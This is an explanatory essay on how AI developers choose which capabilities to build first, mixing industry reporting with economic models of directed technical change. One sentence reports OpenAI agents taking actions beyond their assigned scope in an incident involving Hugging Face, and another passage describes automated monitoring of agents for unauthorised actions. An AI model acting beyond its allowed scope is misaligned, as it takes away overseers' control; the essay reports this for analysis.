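# What determines which capabilities AI developers choose to build first

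## What it means for one capability to come before another

A capability of an AI system is a kind of task that the system can do to a stated standard, such as fixing faulty software or changing a person's opinion. Improving a capability takes computing power (compute), skilled staff and data. No developer has enough of these to improve everything at once, so each has to choose which capabilities to work on first. Economists call the way research effort is divided among technologies the direction of innovation, as distinct from the total amount of effort. In their formal theory of directed technical change, expected profit determines this direction.

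Suppose a developer has a fixed number of chips for the coming year and three teams that want them. While one team is using a chip, the other two can't. The first team builds coding agents, which are systems that write and repair software over many steps with little supervision. The second builds a model that generates video. The third builds tools that let researchers examine the activity inside a trained model and work out why it gave a particular answer.

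OpenAI faced part of this choice in March 2026, when it announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app. It did so to narrow its focus and its use of staff and compute, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Sora used a lot of compute, and its downloads had fallen 45% by January. The week before the announcement, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told employees that the company was pausing "side quests" and turning towards high-productivity uses such as coding, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Sora's team continued its research on simulating the physical world, now for robotics.

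Safety research uses the same chips. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people, it promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it, and instead got far less from an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Fortune did not name these people, but their account is consistent with Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, in which Brockman describes the allocation of compute as the subject of the company's most intense internal conversations.

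Most of this dividing happens before the final training run, the one that produces a released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what share of research compute spending goes into final runs. For OpenAI in 2024 it was 9.6% of about $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, it was 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. For MiniMax, there is also a rare estimate of how a company split its compute between video and everything else. Denain and Wu put the final training of its video model, Hailuo 02, at about $18 million (range $5 million to $51 million), or some 40% of the company's total for final runs in 2025. The Hailuo models brought in about a third of revenue. Denain and Wu cited that revenue share as a reason to find their estimate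 plausible, so the two figures are not independent evidence that compute follows sales.

### How a model gets its abilities

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculations joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers train the model in stages by adjusting these weights. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text or other data, and each adjustment makes it slightly better at predicting that data. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes the result as knowledge without behaviour, meaning that the model has absorbed a lot but does not yet reliably follow instructions.

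Post-training covers everything after pretraining. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good examples, and they may then adjust it towards the answers that people prefer. Imitation is stable and takes little compute, but even a model that imitates perfectly is only as good as whoever produced the examples.

Reinforcement learning, usually the last stage of training, uses scores instead of examples. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. In Verma's example, four attempts at a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. A common method called GRPO compares each score with the group's average, here 0.5. Each attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation (also 0.5 here), so the right answers get +1 and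 the wrong ones get −1. If all four attempts fail, every score equals the average and the procedure has nothing to reinforce. One of Verma's own runs stayed at a reward of zero for 156 steps for this reason.

Reinforcement learning constrains the order of capabilities because it can improve a capability only where the model sometimes succeeds and something can grade the result. It works best on checkable tasks, which a program can score reliably and with little compute. In Verma's experiments, it mostly made models more dependable at things they could already do. Accuracy on the first attempt rose about two points, while the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell about three points. Verma used small models and one or a few chips, so the result may not hold for the largest developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements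 in leading models since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Developers choose the tasks used in post-training, so this shift gives them more control over which capabilities improve.

Developers choose capabilities through concrete decisions, such as which training prompts to use. For the reinforcement learning stage of the open model *Olmo 3* (2025), its developers assembled about 100,000 prompts in four domains: mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Four different domains would have produced a somewhat different model. Developers also influence capabilities through the reward, since whoever writes the grader decides what counts as success. They also decide how to assign staff and compute to projects and which products to pursue. Simo's instruction took effect through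 the choice of products.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company could make its models better at mathematics research with additional focus, but gives priority to automating AI research and to alignment, the work of getting AI to do the right thing by human standards. Pachocki also writes that developers have limited control over what they get, because large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

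### Three senses of "first"

The claim that coding came before persuasion might mean that an AI system reached a measured standard in coding before any system reached one in persuasion. The standard could be a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) or a threshold in a company's safety policy. The order depends on the standards chosen, because a low standard for coding and a high one for persuasion can make coding come first. A fair comparison therefore needs two standards that are about equally demanding, such as matching a skilled person at each.

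The claim might instead be about release, the date when customers could first use the capability. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that a model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In mid-August Astra was still an upcoming model, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Going by release dates would therefore place the capability later than OpenAI's own staff did. An unreleased capability can also cause harm. OpenAI had already suspended research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, after its agents took actions beyond their assigned scope in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

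A harmful capability can also come early in a relative sense, by arriving before the safeguard that would contain the harm. Let H be the date when the capability is available to someone who would misuse it, or present in a system that might do damage unprompted, and let S be the date when the safeguard is working. If S is later than H, the world is exposed for a period of S − H. If H is 2027 and S is 2029, the exposure lasts two years. It still lasts two years if both dates come a year earlier, but only one year if S alone comes a year earlier or H alone comes a year later. This is crude, since most safeguards are partial and arrive gradually, but it shows why speeding up all development differs from changing its order.

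In August 2026, OpenAI tried to delay new capabilities and bring safeguards forward. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, kept its largest planned run on hold, and extended its monitoring of models in training and testing. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the work being monitored, so the safeguard and the capability compete for the same chips. Pachocki warns that progress in alignment may not outpace general progress by enough.

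Which sense of "before" to use depends on the question. Measured dates are closest to research decisions, so they are the better guide to how scarce labour, data and prestige affect a developer's choices. Revenue affects those choices through products, so release dates also matter when studying its effect. Measured dates can show whether autonomy (the ability to carry out long tasks with little human direction) or persuasion came early compared with other capabilities, but only the relative sense can show whether either came too early, because that depends on safeguards.

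### Hazardous and safety-relevant capabilities

A hazardous capability is one that can cause serious harm, either through misuse or through the system's own actions. Persuasion is hazardous mostly through misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. Autonomy can cause unintended harm because people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

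A safety-relevant capability helps people understand, oversee or correct AI systems, or defend against harm from them. Examples include explaining what goes on inside a model and monitoring AI agents for unauthorised actions. OpenAI now uses other AI systems for much of this monitoring. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

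Finding flaws in software belongs in both categories, because the same list of flaws can help the software's owner repair it and a criminal break into it. In one competition cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Pachocki writes of a "narrow window" for using the best available models to make critical systems more secure, presumably because few people have access to the strongest models so far. How much this window helps defenders depends largely on whether flaws can be repaired as quickly as they are found.

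Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues further divide protective technologies into three kinds. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, for example by training a model to be honest about its actions. Defensive technologies reduce the risk without changing the risky technology, for example by repairing software that a model might attack. Substitutes offer similar benefits at less risk, as clean energy can when it replaces fossil fuels. The distinction matters in practice because defensive work does not need the cooperation of whoever built the risky system.

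### Why the order matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this concern its usual name, differential technological development, which is the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably can't be stopped, because some developers would evade a ban, but that people can affect how fast technologies arrive and potentially in what order. In his example, nanotechnology, defences should be in place before many independent powers can use it to attack, since a technology that many already share is extremely hard to contain. Developments that help attack and defence equally count as neutral.

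The definition of differential technological development has changed a little since 2002, when Bostrom wrote of slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies. A 2019 restatement refers instead to slowing their development. Nielsen (2024) presents the two versions together in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. A company that trains a dangerous model but never uses it would meet only the 2002 standard. Sandbrink and colleagues emphasize relative timing, which suits AI better because it focuses on a particular hazard and what would contain it.

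Order might matter even if every capability arrives in the end. Bostrom has proposed a "technology completion conjecture", on which people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology allows, unless research effectively stops. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, accepts that this may be roughly true but still thinks the order is worth influencing. A capability that arrives late doesn't undo the harm done in the meantime. Sandberg points out that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, and would then have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the New World. Early technologies also gain an advantage because they attract investment, set standards and shape the law, and later ones have to compete under those conditions. This advantage may disappear in the very long run, but people could be exposed to a serious hazard for decades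 before it does.

All of this assumes that people can tell dangerous technologies from protective ones, and Nielsen doubts that they can do so reliably. A missile shield looks defensive, but it might make the country behind it readier to strike first. A vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included surveillance and superintelligence, which many people would now consider dangerous. Nielsen grants that the answer is often reasonably clear for current technologies, so his objection is strongest against long-range bets. But the problem has already arisen in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was an advance in alignment, and Pachocki notes that it was also key to training the early AI assistants. Work that made models easier to direct therefore helped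 create the product that developers then raced to improve.

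## The economic theory of which technologies get invented

An AI developer that moves chips from video to coding is making a kind of choice that economists have studied in other industries for almost a century. They began by asking whether rising wages lead inventors to concentrate on machines that need fewer workers. In the modern theory, a large supply of workers can attract inventors just as a shortage can.

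### Hicks and induced invention

In *The Theory of Wages*, Hicks (1932) wanted to explain why so many inventions save labour. He divided the inputs to production into labour and capital, and asked how an invention changes each input's marginal product, which is the amount that one more unit of it would add to output. An invention that raises the marginal product of capital by 10% and that of labour by 4% is labour-saving in Hicks's sense, even though it makes workers more productive. A capital-saving invention raises the marginal product of labour proportionally more than that of capital, and a neutral one raises both in the same proportion.

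Hicks could easily find labour-saving inventions, but he had trouble naming an important capital-saving one apart from wireless. He thought this might be partly an illusion, since labour-saving inventions cause more social friction and people notice them more. His main explanation, though, was that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", aimed at using less of whatever has become more expensive. Capital had grown faster than the labour force in Europe for several centuries, which made labour relatively expensive. Hicks called inventions that respond to a change in relative prices "induced" and all others "autonomous". If autonomous inventions save labour about as often as they save capital, while nearly all induced ones save labour, then most inventions with any bias will save labour.

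Hicks noticed that some induced inventions would have been profitable even at the old prices, if anyone had known about them. He thought they were uncommon, and singled them out because he believed only they were likely to reduce workers' real income. They are also hard for his theory to explain, because a firm that could have cut its costs all along had reason to look for a way before wages rose.

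The economist W. E. G. Salter made a more general objection in 1960, that a firm wants to lower its total costs and doesn't care which cost falls. Suppose a firm spends $60 on labour and $40 on capital for each unit of output. An invention that saves $5 of labour is worth as much to it as one that saves $5 of capital. A 1% saving is worth more on labour (60 cents) than on capital (40 cents), but this settles the direction of research only if a 1% saving is about equally hard to invent in both cases. Hicks did not explain how hard each would be. A theory of the direction of innovation needs to include both the value of an invention and the cost of finding it.

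Economists returned to the problem in the 1960s, but they had to assume a rule for how technology would respond to prices, and their results depended heavily on which rule they chose, as the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu notes in *Distorted Innovation* (2023). *Directed technological change* (2025), a history of the idea, says economists largely neglected it until recently. The modern theory dates from a 1998 paper in which Acemoglu made inventors' profits an explicit part of the model. His *Directed Technical Change* (2002) then developed a general framework and applied it to various historical cases.

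In the 1998 paper, Acemoglu tried to explain why the pay of college-educated workers in the United States rose sharply relative to that of other workers in the 1980s. Their number had grown quickly, which should have lowered their relative pay, and it did fall for a time in the 1970s. He proposed that this growth had made it more profitable to invent technologies for skilled workers to use. The theory could also account for the opposite pattern in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when the supply of unskilled workers grew and interchangeable parts replaced skilled craftsmen working by hand.

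### A model with two inputs

Acemoglu's lecture notes, *14.452 Economic Growth* (2024), derive the model step by step. The economy has two inputs, Z and L, which could be skilled and unskilled workers. Each group uses its own machines to make its own product, and other firms combine the two products into something that people consume. N_Z is the number of types of machine for Z workers, and N_L is the number for L workers. A greater variety of machines makes a group more productive, so N_Z and N_L measure how advanced each group's technology is.

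Inventors decide which group to invent for. A given amount of research spending produces η_Z new machine types for Z or η_L for L. An inventor gets a permanent patent and sells the machine at a fixed margin over its cost. The yearly profit from a machine then depends on how many workers could use it and on how much their product sells for. Dividing this profit by the interest rate gives the value of the patent, V. The relative value of inventing for Z is

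V_Z / V_L = (p_Z / p_L)^(1/β) × (Z / L)

where p_Z and p_L are the prices of the two products, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how production depends on workers as opposed to machines. The price term is the price effect: when a product is expensive, its makers will buy more machines to produce it. The ratio Z/L is the market size effect, since a machine that more workers can use will sell more copies. Scarcity of Z workers raises the price of what they make but leaves fewer of them to use the machine, so it pushes the value of the invention in both directions at once.

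To find out which push is stronger, we need to know how much the price changes. Having more Z workers, or better machines for them, increases the supply of their product and makes it cheaper. The size of this fall depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the wage of Z workers rises by 1% relative to that of L workers, and technology stays the same, firms reduce their use of Z relative to L by σ%. At σ = 2 the inputs are good substitutes, and at σ = 0.5 firms need them in fairly fixed proportions. Working out the prices and substituting them into the first equation gives

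V_Z / V_L = constant × (N_Z / N_L)^(−1/σ) × (Z / L)^((σ−1)/σ)

The constant reflects the weight of the two products in final consumption. The negative power on N_Z/N_L means that inventing for Z becomes less valuable as Z technology gets ahead of L technology, because the additional output lowers the price.

This also determines where research stops moving. If a dollar of research earns more in Z than in L, inventors will work on Z until the advantage disappears. In the long run both directions must pay equally, so η_Z × V_Z = η_L × V_L. Writing η for relative research productivity, η_Z/η_L, we can solve for the technology ratio:

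N_Z / N_L = constant × η^σ × (Z / L)^(σ−1)

This matches the long-run ratio in Acemoglu's lecture, where the constant is γ^ε. Here γ is the relative weight of the two products, and ε measures how easily buyers replace one with the other. The more general model in *Distorted Innovation* gives the same exponents on η and Z/L if the two directions have equal profit margins and resource costs, and earlier research gives neither an advantage.

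### Working through the numbers

The formula has only two exponents, so it is easy to see the effect of doubling the supply of Z workers or the productivity of research on Z.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Technology ratio after Z/L doubles | Technology ratio after η doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as large | 1.41 times as large |
| 1 | unchanged | 2 times as large |
| 2 | 2 times as large | 4 times as large |

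If Z/L doubles and σ is 2, the market for Z machines doubles, which by itself would double the value of inventing one. But Z workers also make more of their product, which lowers its price and multiplies the value by 0.71. Overall, the value of a Z machine rises by 41% relative to an L machine. Inventors respond by creating more Z machines until N_Z/N_L has doubled, when the price has fallen far enough to make both directions equally profitable again.

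At σ = 0.5 the market still doubles, but the price effect multiplies the value by 0.25, so inventing for Z is worth only half as much as before. Similarly, if a factory needs one engine for every car body and suddenly has twice as many people making bodies, it will be short of engines, and an invention that speeds up engine-making becomes more valuable than one that speeds up body-making. Inventors therefore turn towards L until the technology ratio has fallen to 0.71 of its old level.

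Research productivity is different because an increase always favours the direction in which it occurs. If a dollar of research buys twice as many Z machines, inventors will keep making them until each is worth half as much relative to an L machine. At σ = 2, this takes a fourfold increase in the technology ratio because the relative price of the Z product falls slowly. At σ = 0.5, a 41% increase is enough. Inventors therefore go further in the direction where research is cheaper when one product can more easily replace the other.

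When σ = 0.5, the change in technology helps Z workers, the group that has grown, relative to L workers, because better machines for L remove the shortage that was holding Z back. Doubling Z/L would cut the relative wage of Z workers to 25% of its old level if technology stayed fixed, and to 35% once technology has adjusted. Acemoglu calls this "weak bias", and it holds at any elasticity except σ = 1, where technology does not respond. It is consistent with what Hicks observed, since a labour-saving invention in his sense favours capital, the input that had been growing faster.

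At σ = 2, the relative wage of Z workers first falls to 71% and then returns to 100%. When σ is above 2, it ends up higher than it started, so a group can raise its own relative pay by becoming more numerous. This effect, called "strong bias", would explain the pay of American graduates in the 1980s. But Acemoglu reports that most estimates of the elasticity between more and less educated workers lie between 1.4 and 2, so this version of the model can't quite explain that pay on its own.

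Better evidence comes from cotton, where a war changed the supply of one input for reasons unrelated to technology. During the American Civil War, British textile firms lost much of their supply of American cotton. Indian cotton was relatively abundant but harder to prepare for spinning. In a 2014 study that Acemoglu summarises, the economist Walker Hanlon found a burst of new spinning patents, apparently directed at Indian cotton. Inventors worked on the plentiful input, as the model predicts when σ is above 1, and Hanlon estimated that it was. The price of Indian cotton even rose relative to other kinds. The study shows that the market size effect can outweigh the price effect, but it covers a single industry and two varieties of the same plant, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

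### How an early lead can last

People who have worked on a technology for years usually have tools and knowledge that make the next improvement cheaper. Economists call this state dependence or path dependence. The model so far has left it out by assuming that a dollar of research buys the same relative progress whatever inventors did before. Acemoglu represents state dependence with a number, δ. If δ is 0, past progress in either technology helps research on both equally. If δ is 1, it helps only research on the same technology.

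Research on the more advanced technology is more productive, but the technology's product is cheaper. Suppose that Z technology is twice as advanced as L technology, that the two are otherwise alike, and that σ is 2. The lower price makes a new Z machine worth 0.71 times as much as a new L machine. If δ is 0.25, research on Z is 1.19 times as productive as research on L, so its return is 0.84 times as high. Inventors prefer L, and L catches up. If δ is 0.75, research on Z is 1.68 times as productive and its return is 1.19 times as high. Inventors prefer Z, which puts Z further ahead and makes research on it even more attractive.

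If δσ is less than 1, the two technologies settle at a stable ratio, but state dependence makes that ratio more sensitive to Z/L and η, because both exponents in the long-run formula are divided by 1 − δσ. With σ = 2 and δ = 0.25, doubling Z/L raises the technology ratio fourfold, compared with twofold without state dependence, and doubling η raises it sixteenfold instead of fourfold. If δσ is greater than 1, only one technology keeps advancing from almost any starting point.

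Acemoglu uses energy as an example. Fossil fuels and renewables are close substitutes for most purposes, and a better solar panel does little to improve coal extraction, so he assumes a σ above 1 and a δ of 1. Because fossil fuels started far ahead, research in the model stays with them unless a government intervenes, even if the economy would have been better off had it started with renewables.

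Something similar could happen with AI capabilities. A developer that has worked on coding for years will have training tasks, graders and specialised staff that make further progress in coding cheaper, which is a reason to expect some state dependence. But if work on coding also makes a model better at mathematics or planning, δ is lower and lock-in is less likely. δ is hard to measure in any industry. *Distorted Innovation* estimates δ and σ for industrial automation, medical research and car engines, but these estimates can't simply be carried over to AI.

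### Applying the model to AI capabilities

To apply the model to AI, let N_Z and N_L stand for the levels of two capabilities, such as repairing software and handling customers' calls, and let Z and L stand for the people and businesses that could use each one. In the long run of the model, both technologies improve at the same rate, so the ratio of N_Z to N_L can be converted into a lead in time. If both double every year, a ratio of 2 means that N_Z is one year ahead of N_L, and a ratio of 4 means that it is two years ahead. The model's predictions about how much of each technology there will be can therefore be used to estimate roughly which capability will reach a comparable standard first.

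Labour scarcity enters mainly through the price effect. A shortage of programmers makes software more expensive, and this raises the value of anything that helps produce it. The same shortage reduces the number of programmers who could use a coding tool. Whether scarcity speeds up invention overall depends on whether the technology lowers or raises the marginal product of labour, as Acemoglu (2009) showed in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*

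Revenue combines price and market size, but inventors care about profit, so *Distorted Innovation* adds profit margins and the cost of resources such as energy. A higher margin usually draws more research. A higher resource cost drives research away when σ is above 1, because customers can switch to the alternative. For AI, the obvious resource is compute. If chips become more expensive, research should shift from capabilities that take a lot of computing to run, such as generating video, to cheaper ones that customers would accept instead. OpenAI's video app Sora was in roughly this position.

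The elasticity of substitution also applies to AI capabilities. An AI that writes code and an AI that checks code are probably poor substitutes, since a company with far more new code than it can review needs better review. Progress in writing code should then raise the return to work on checking it. Generated video and generated images are closer substitutes for making advertisements, so progress in one may take customers from the other.

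Data enters the formula through η, the productivity of research. The same chips and staff will produce more progress on a task with millions of examples and a program that can grade new attempts than on a task where an expert has to judge every attempt. Because the formula raises η to the power σ, an advantage in data matters most when customers can easily replace one capability with another. If research is three times as productive in one direction as in another, that direction ends up nine times as advanced at σ = 2 but only 1.7 times as advanced at σ = 0.5, other things being equal.

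In the basic equations, inventors want only money. Acemoglu notes that researchers may also prefer a direction because it is more exciting or does more for their reputations, and his example is the wish to build AI that equals people at a range of tasks. He leaves these motives out of the formal analysis because it is hard to know objectively whether a popular topic is a fad. A simple way to add prestige is to treat it as a bonus on top of profit. If the bonus for working on Z is worth 20% of the profit, research on Z is 1.2 times as rewarding, and at σ = 2 the technology ratio rises by a factor of 1.44.

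A 20% increase in η would have the same effect, so someone who saw only that Z was ahead couldn't tell whether research on Z was easier or researchers enjoyed it more. Evidence about researchers' pay could help, since people who value prestige may accept less money to work on a prestigious problem.

In this theory, harm to outsiders does not by itself affect the direction of research. *Distorted Innovation* includes a term for the damage or benefit that a technology brings to the public, but the term affects only the public's welfare. Scientists and firms ignore these effects, which therefore "play no role in the equilibrium allocation". An AI capability that helps criminals would attract as much research as a harmless one with the same profits and the same η. Benefits to outsiders don't attract research either, which is a problem for work that makes AI safer for people who never pay for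 it. Harm affects research only when laws or customers make the developer bear some of the cost.

### Where the fit is poor

The model has many small inventors who take one another's behaviour as given, but frontier AI has a few large companies that watch each other closely. When inventors in the model improve Z technology, they lower the price, which makes further work on Z less profitable. A rival's progress in coding may instead lead an AI company to spend more on coding because it is afraid of losing customers. Acemoglu mentions such "defensive innovations" in a footnote but doesn't model them. Companies also work on many capabilities at once, whereas in the model all research goes to whichever technology is behind until the long-run ratio is restored.

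A deeper difficulty is that the economic model has two separate stocks of machines. Inventors can add to one without adding to the other, although what they learn may help later research on both. A general-purpose AI model is a single product, and one training run can raise several capabilities at once, whether or not the developer wanted all of them. Economists call this joint production. Where it is strong, a capability's own profitability may not explain why it was developed, because a developer might get persuasion as a by-product of training a model to write well. The theory applies best to post-training, where developers choose tasks one domain at a time, and less well to pretraining.

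Demand for AI may also change less smoothly than it does in the equations. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, modelled a worker deciding whether to use an AI tool that is good at some mixtures of tasks and bad at others. Supervising the tool takes time that she could spend doing the tasks herself. If a programmer can write eight software tests in an hour, a tool that produces six for each hour of supervision is useless to her. A tool that produces ten might be worth using, but only if her job needs more tests. Near the point where a tool becomes worth using, a small improvement can greatly widen the range of tools that workers adopt. A capability might therefore earn almost nothing for years and then quickly gain a large market. Koren and colleagues take the tool as given and leave open how training data and market incentives shape what it can do.

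A developer has to pay for research before the market exists. In the model, an invention is worth a steady profit divided by the interest rate, but much of the value of an AI company may lie in products that nobody has built yet. Replacing current profit with expected future profit allows for this, but it makes the theory much harder to test. Almost any project looks profitable if investors are optimistic enough, so the theory could explain almost any investment unless there is evidence of what investors expected at the time, such as their forecasts or the terms on which they provided money.

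### Cases that separate the forces

Coding is a poor test of the theory because all the forces favour it. Programmers are expensive, businesses will pay for software, programs can check much of the work, and AI researchers admire good coding systems. We'd expect coding to come first whether wages, data, prestige or revenue matters most. Capabilities that only some forces favour are a better test.

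Many answers in mathematics are easy to check, and solving a famous problem brings a lot of prestige, but few people earn their living by proving theorems. Rapid progress in mathematics would therefore be evidence against the view that developers mainly follow wages and direct revenue. It would not show whether research productivity or prestige was responsible, since both would favor mathematics. The evidence would also be weaker if developers work on mathematics because they think it will improve reasoning in products that sell.

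Management work has nearly the opposite profile. Companies employ many managers and pay them well, but it can take years to find out whether a decision was good, and even then the result may have been luck. Automating management tasks is also unlikely to bring a researcher much prestige. If wages and market size alone determined what developers automate first, they should automate management early. A long delay would suggest that low research productivity, low prestige or both were holding it back.

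Video generation can help separate two data-related factors, the quantity of data and the ability to check results automatically. Recordings are plentiful, but no program can reliably decide whether a film is good. Video should therefore do well if quantity matters more, and fall behind mathematics if checking does. Video also attracts public attention but uses a lot of compute, so it tests how long a developer will support an impressive capability that earns too little.

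Robotics has a very large potential market and high prestige, but data on physical actions is scarce and robots can only practise in the real world in real time. Slow progress in robotics would therefore suggest low research productivity rather than a lack of demand or enthusiasm, though the cost and reliability of the hardware could also be responsible. Comparing robotics with management might help to isolate the effect of prestige, because automating either would replace expensive labour and both are difficult to train AI to do, but researchers are much more likely to dream of building a robot.

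## Labour scarcity and high wages

If programmers are scarce and expensive, companies have a reason to want machines that can program. Economic historians have long made this argument about factories. H. J. Habakkuk claimed in 1962 that American industry mechanised faster than British industry in the nineteenth century because American workers were harder to find. More recently, Robert Allen has argued that high wages in eighteenth-century Britain were the main cause of the Industrial Revolution. The spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once, spread rapidly in Britain but much more slowly in France and India, where it saved less money because wages were lower.

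But in most models of economic growth, scarce labour slows invention. A firm with fewer workers has fewer people to use a new machine, and high wages leave it with less profit to spend on one. In the 2010 version of *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu worked out when each argument is right.

### When a shortage speeds up invention

Let L be the number of workers and θ the level of technology. Output is G(L, θ), with capital and land held fixed, and developing the technology costs C(θ). The inventor chooses the θ that makes G − C as large as possible, and so keeps improving the technology until the next improvement adds no more to output than it costs. A shortage of workers then speeds up invention if it makes the next improvement more valuable, and slows it down if it makes the improvement less valuable. This depends on the sign of

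∂²G / ∂L∂θ

The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so this quantity measures both how better technology changes the value of one more worker and how one more worker changes the value of better technology. If it is negative, Acemoglu calls the technology "strongly labour saving", and scarce labour encourages inventors to advance it. If it is positive, the technology is "strongly labour complementary", and scarce labour discourages them. "Strongly labour saving" is a stricter standard than Hicks's "labour-saving", because the technology has to reduce what an extra worker adds to output.

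In his example of labour-saving technology, θ measures how far machines have taken over tasks from workers, and the inventor's best choice is θ = 1 − L^(1/3). With a labour supply of 1/64 (in units where capital and land are both 1), θ is 0.75 and the wage is 4. If the government then sets a minimum wage of 5, employment falls to 1/125 and θ rises to 0.80. Firms cut almost half the jobs, but output rises by about 3%, before subtracting the cost of the invention, because machines do more of the work.

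Scarce labour can also weaken the incentive to invent. Suppose that output is θ√L, where θ is the level of technology and L is the number of workers. Better technology then makes every worker more productive by the same proportion. With 100 workers, raising θ from 1 to 2 adds 10 units of output. With 25 workers it adds only 5, so the inventor has half as much to gain. This is a simple case of the widely used Cobb-Douglas production function. Acemoglu shows that technology in this function is always labour complementary when the exponents are fixed.

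For AI, the condition implies that a shortage of programmers should favour agents that take over whole tasks more than tools that need a programmer to operate them. But a tool's effect on the value of an extra programmer can depend on the employer. Suppose a tool doubles the amount of code each programmer can write. A bank that only has to keep a fixed set of programs running now needs half as many programmers, so an extra one is worth less to it. A software company with a long list of products it hasn't had time to build might find an extra programmer more valuable.

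Acemoglu gives an exact condition for when technology that multiplies each worker's output is labour saving, assuming constant returns to labour and capital. Labour's total income divided by capital's must be less than (1 − σ)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. At σ = 0.5 the threshold is 1, so the technology is labour saving when workers earn less in total than the owners of capital. The technology is never labour saving if σ is 1 or more. An economy with a low σ resembles the bank, since it has little use for additional labour without additional capital.

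Acemoglu's basic theorem assumes that a single company sells the technology to everyone else, but he extends it to a few competing suppliers. This extension is closer to the AI industry than his earlier model, which had many small inventors. He also finds that scarcity can speed up technological progress in some industries while slowing it in others, so a general shortage of workers does not necessarily speed up AI as a whole.

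### Patents, robots and tomatoes

Evidence from before modern AI mostly concerns machines that replace manual workers, where the theory predicts that high wages will encourage invention. In *Automating Labor* (2019), Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues identified automation patents by searching machinery patents for words connected with robots and automatic control. They estimated labour costs for each firm's potential customers by averaging wages across 41 countries, with more weight on countries where the firm had patented in the past. A 1% rise in low-skilled wages led to roughly 2% to 4% more automation patents, but they found no such effect on other machinery patents.

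Higher wages for skilled workers tended to reduce automation patents. This fits Acemoglu's condition well, because an automated factory needs fewer production-line workers but still needs technicians and engineers. Some other factor could both raise wages and encourage automation, so the economists also looked at Germany's Hartz reforms of the early 2000s, which made labour cheaper and easier to hire. After the reforms, firms more exposed to the German market produced relatively fewer automation patents.

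Acemoglu and Restrepo studied ageing as a source of labour scarcity in *Demographics and Automation* (2022). Middle-aged workers do much of the manual work in factories, so a country where many of them are nearing retirement will have fewer people to do it. Differences in ageing accounted for about 35% of the variation between countries in how quickly they adopted industrial robots. Robots can't have caused the ageing, because the number of people now in middle age depends mostly on births decades ago. But countries that age quickly may differ from others in ways that also favour robots, such as having large car industries. The 35% figure also covers buying robots rather than inventing them, though Acemoglu and Restrepo found more automation patents in countries that aged faster.

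The cleanest test comes from American farming, where the government ended the Bracero programme at the close of 1964. At its peak in the 1950s, the programme brought more than 400,000 Mexican workers a year to American farms. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2023) uses the text of patents to match them to crops, and compares crops that had relied heavily on these workers with crops that had not. Patenting rose sharply for the crops that lost the most labour, and the effect was stronger for the tasks that needed the most labour, as we would expect if inventors were responding to the shortage.

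Farm owners still lost out overall, judging by the value of their farms. A labour shortage can lead to new machines and leave the people who buy them worse off than when labour was cheap. Likewise, the existence of AI that replaces expensive workers would not show that employers had gained from the shortage.

San's result can be reconciled with the burst of patents for Indian cotton during the American Civil War, when inventors worked on the input that had become relatively plentiful, if the theory distinguishes machines that use an input from machines that replace it. Spinning machinery is useless without cotton, whereas a mechanical harvester is most useful when there is nobody to pick the crop.

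All three studies concern physical machines and mostly manual work. They also compare fairly similar inventions under different labour conditions. An engineer who could design a tomato harvester in 1960 could probably also design one in 1966, but the amount growers would pay for it had changed. AI developers, by contrast, choose among very different tasks, and research may be many times more productive on some than on others.

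### AI benchmarks and the wage bill

The simplest way to apply the theory to AI is to calculate each occupation's wage bill, which is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay. If employers would pay to replace some fixed share of each wage bill, developers should work hardest on occupations with large wage bills, as long as the work is done on a computer. The wage bill reflects both scarcity, through pay, and market size, through the number of workers.

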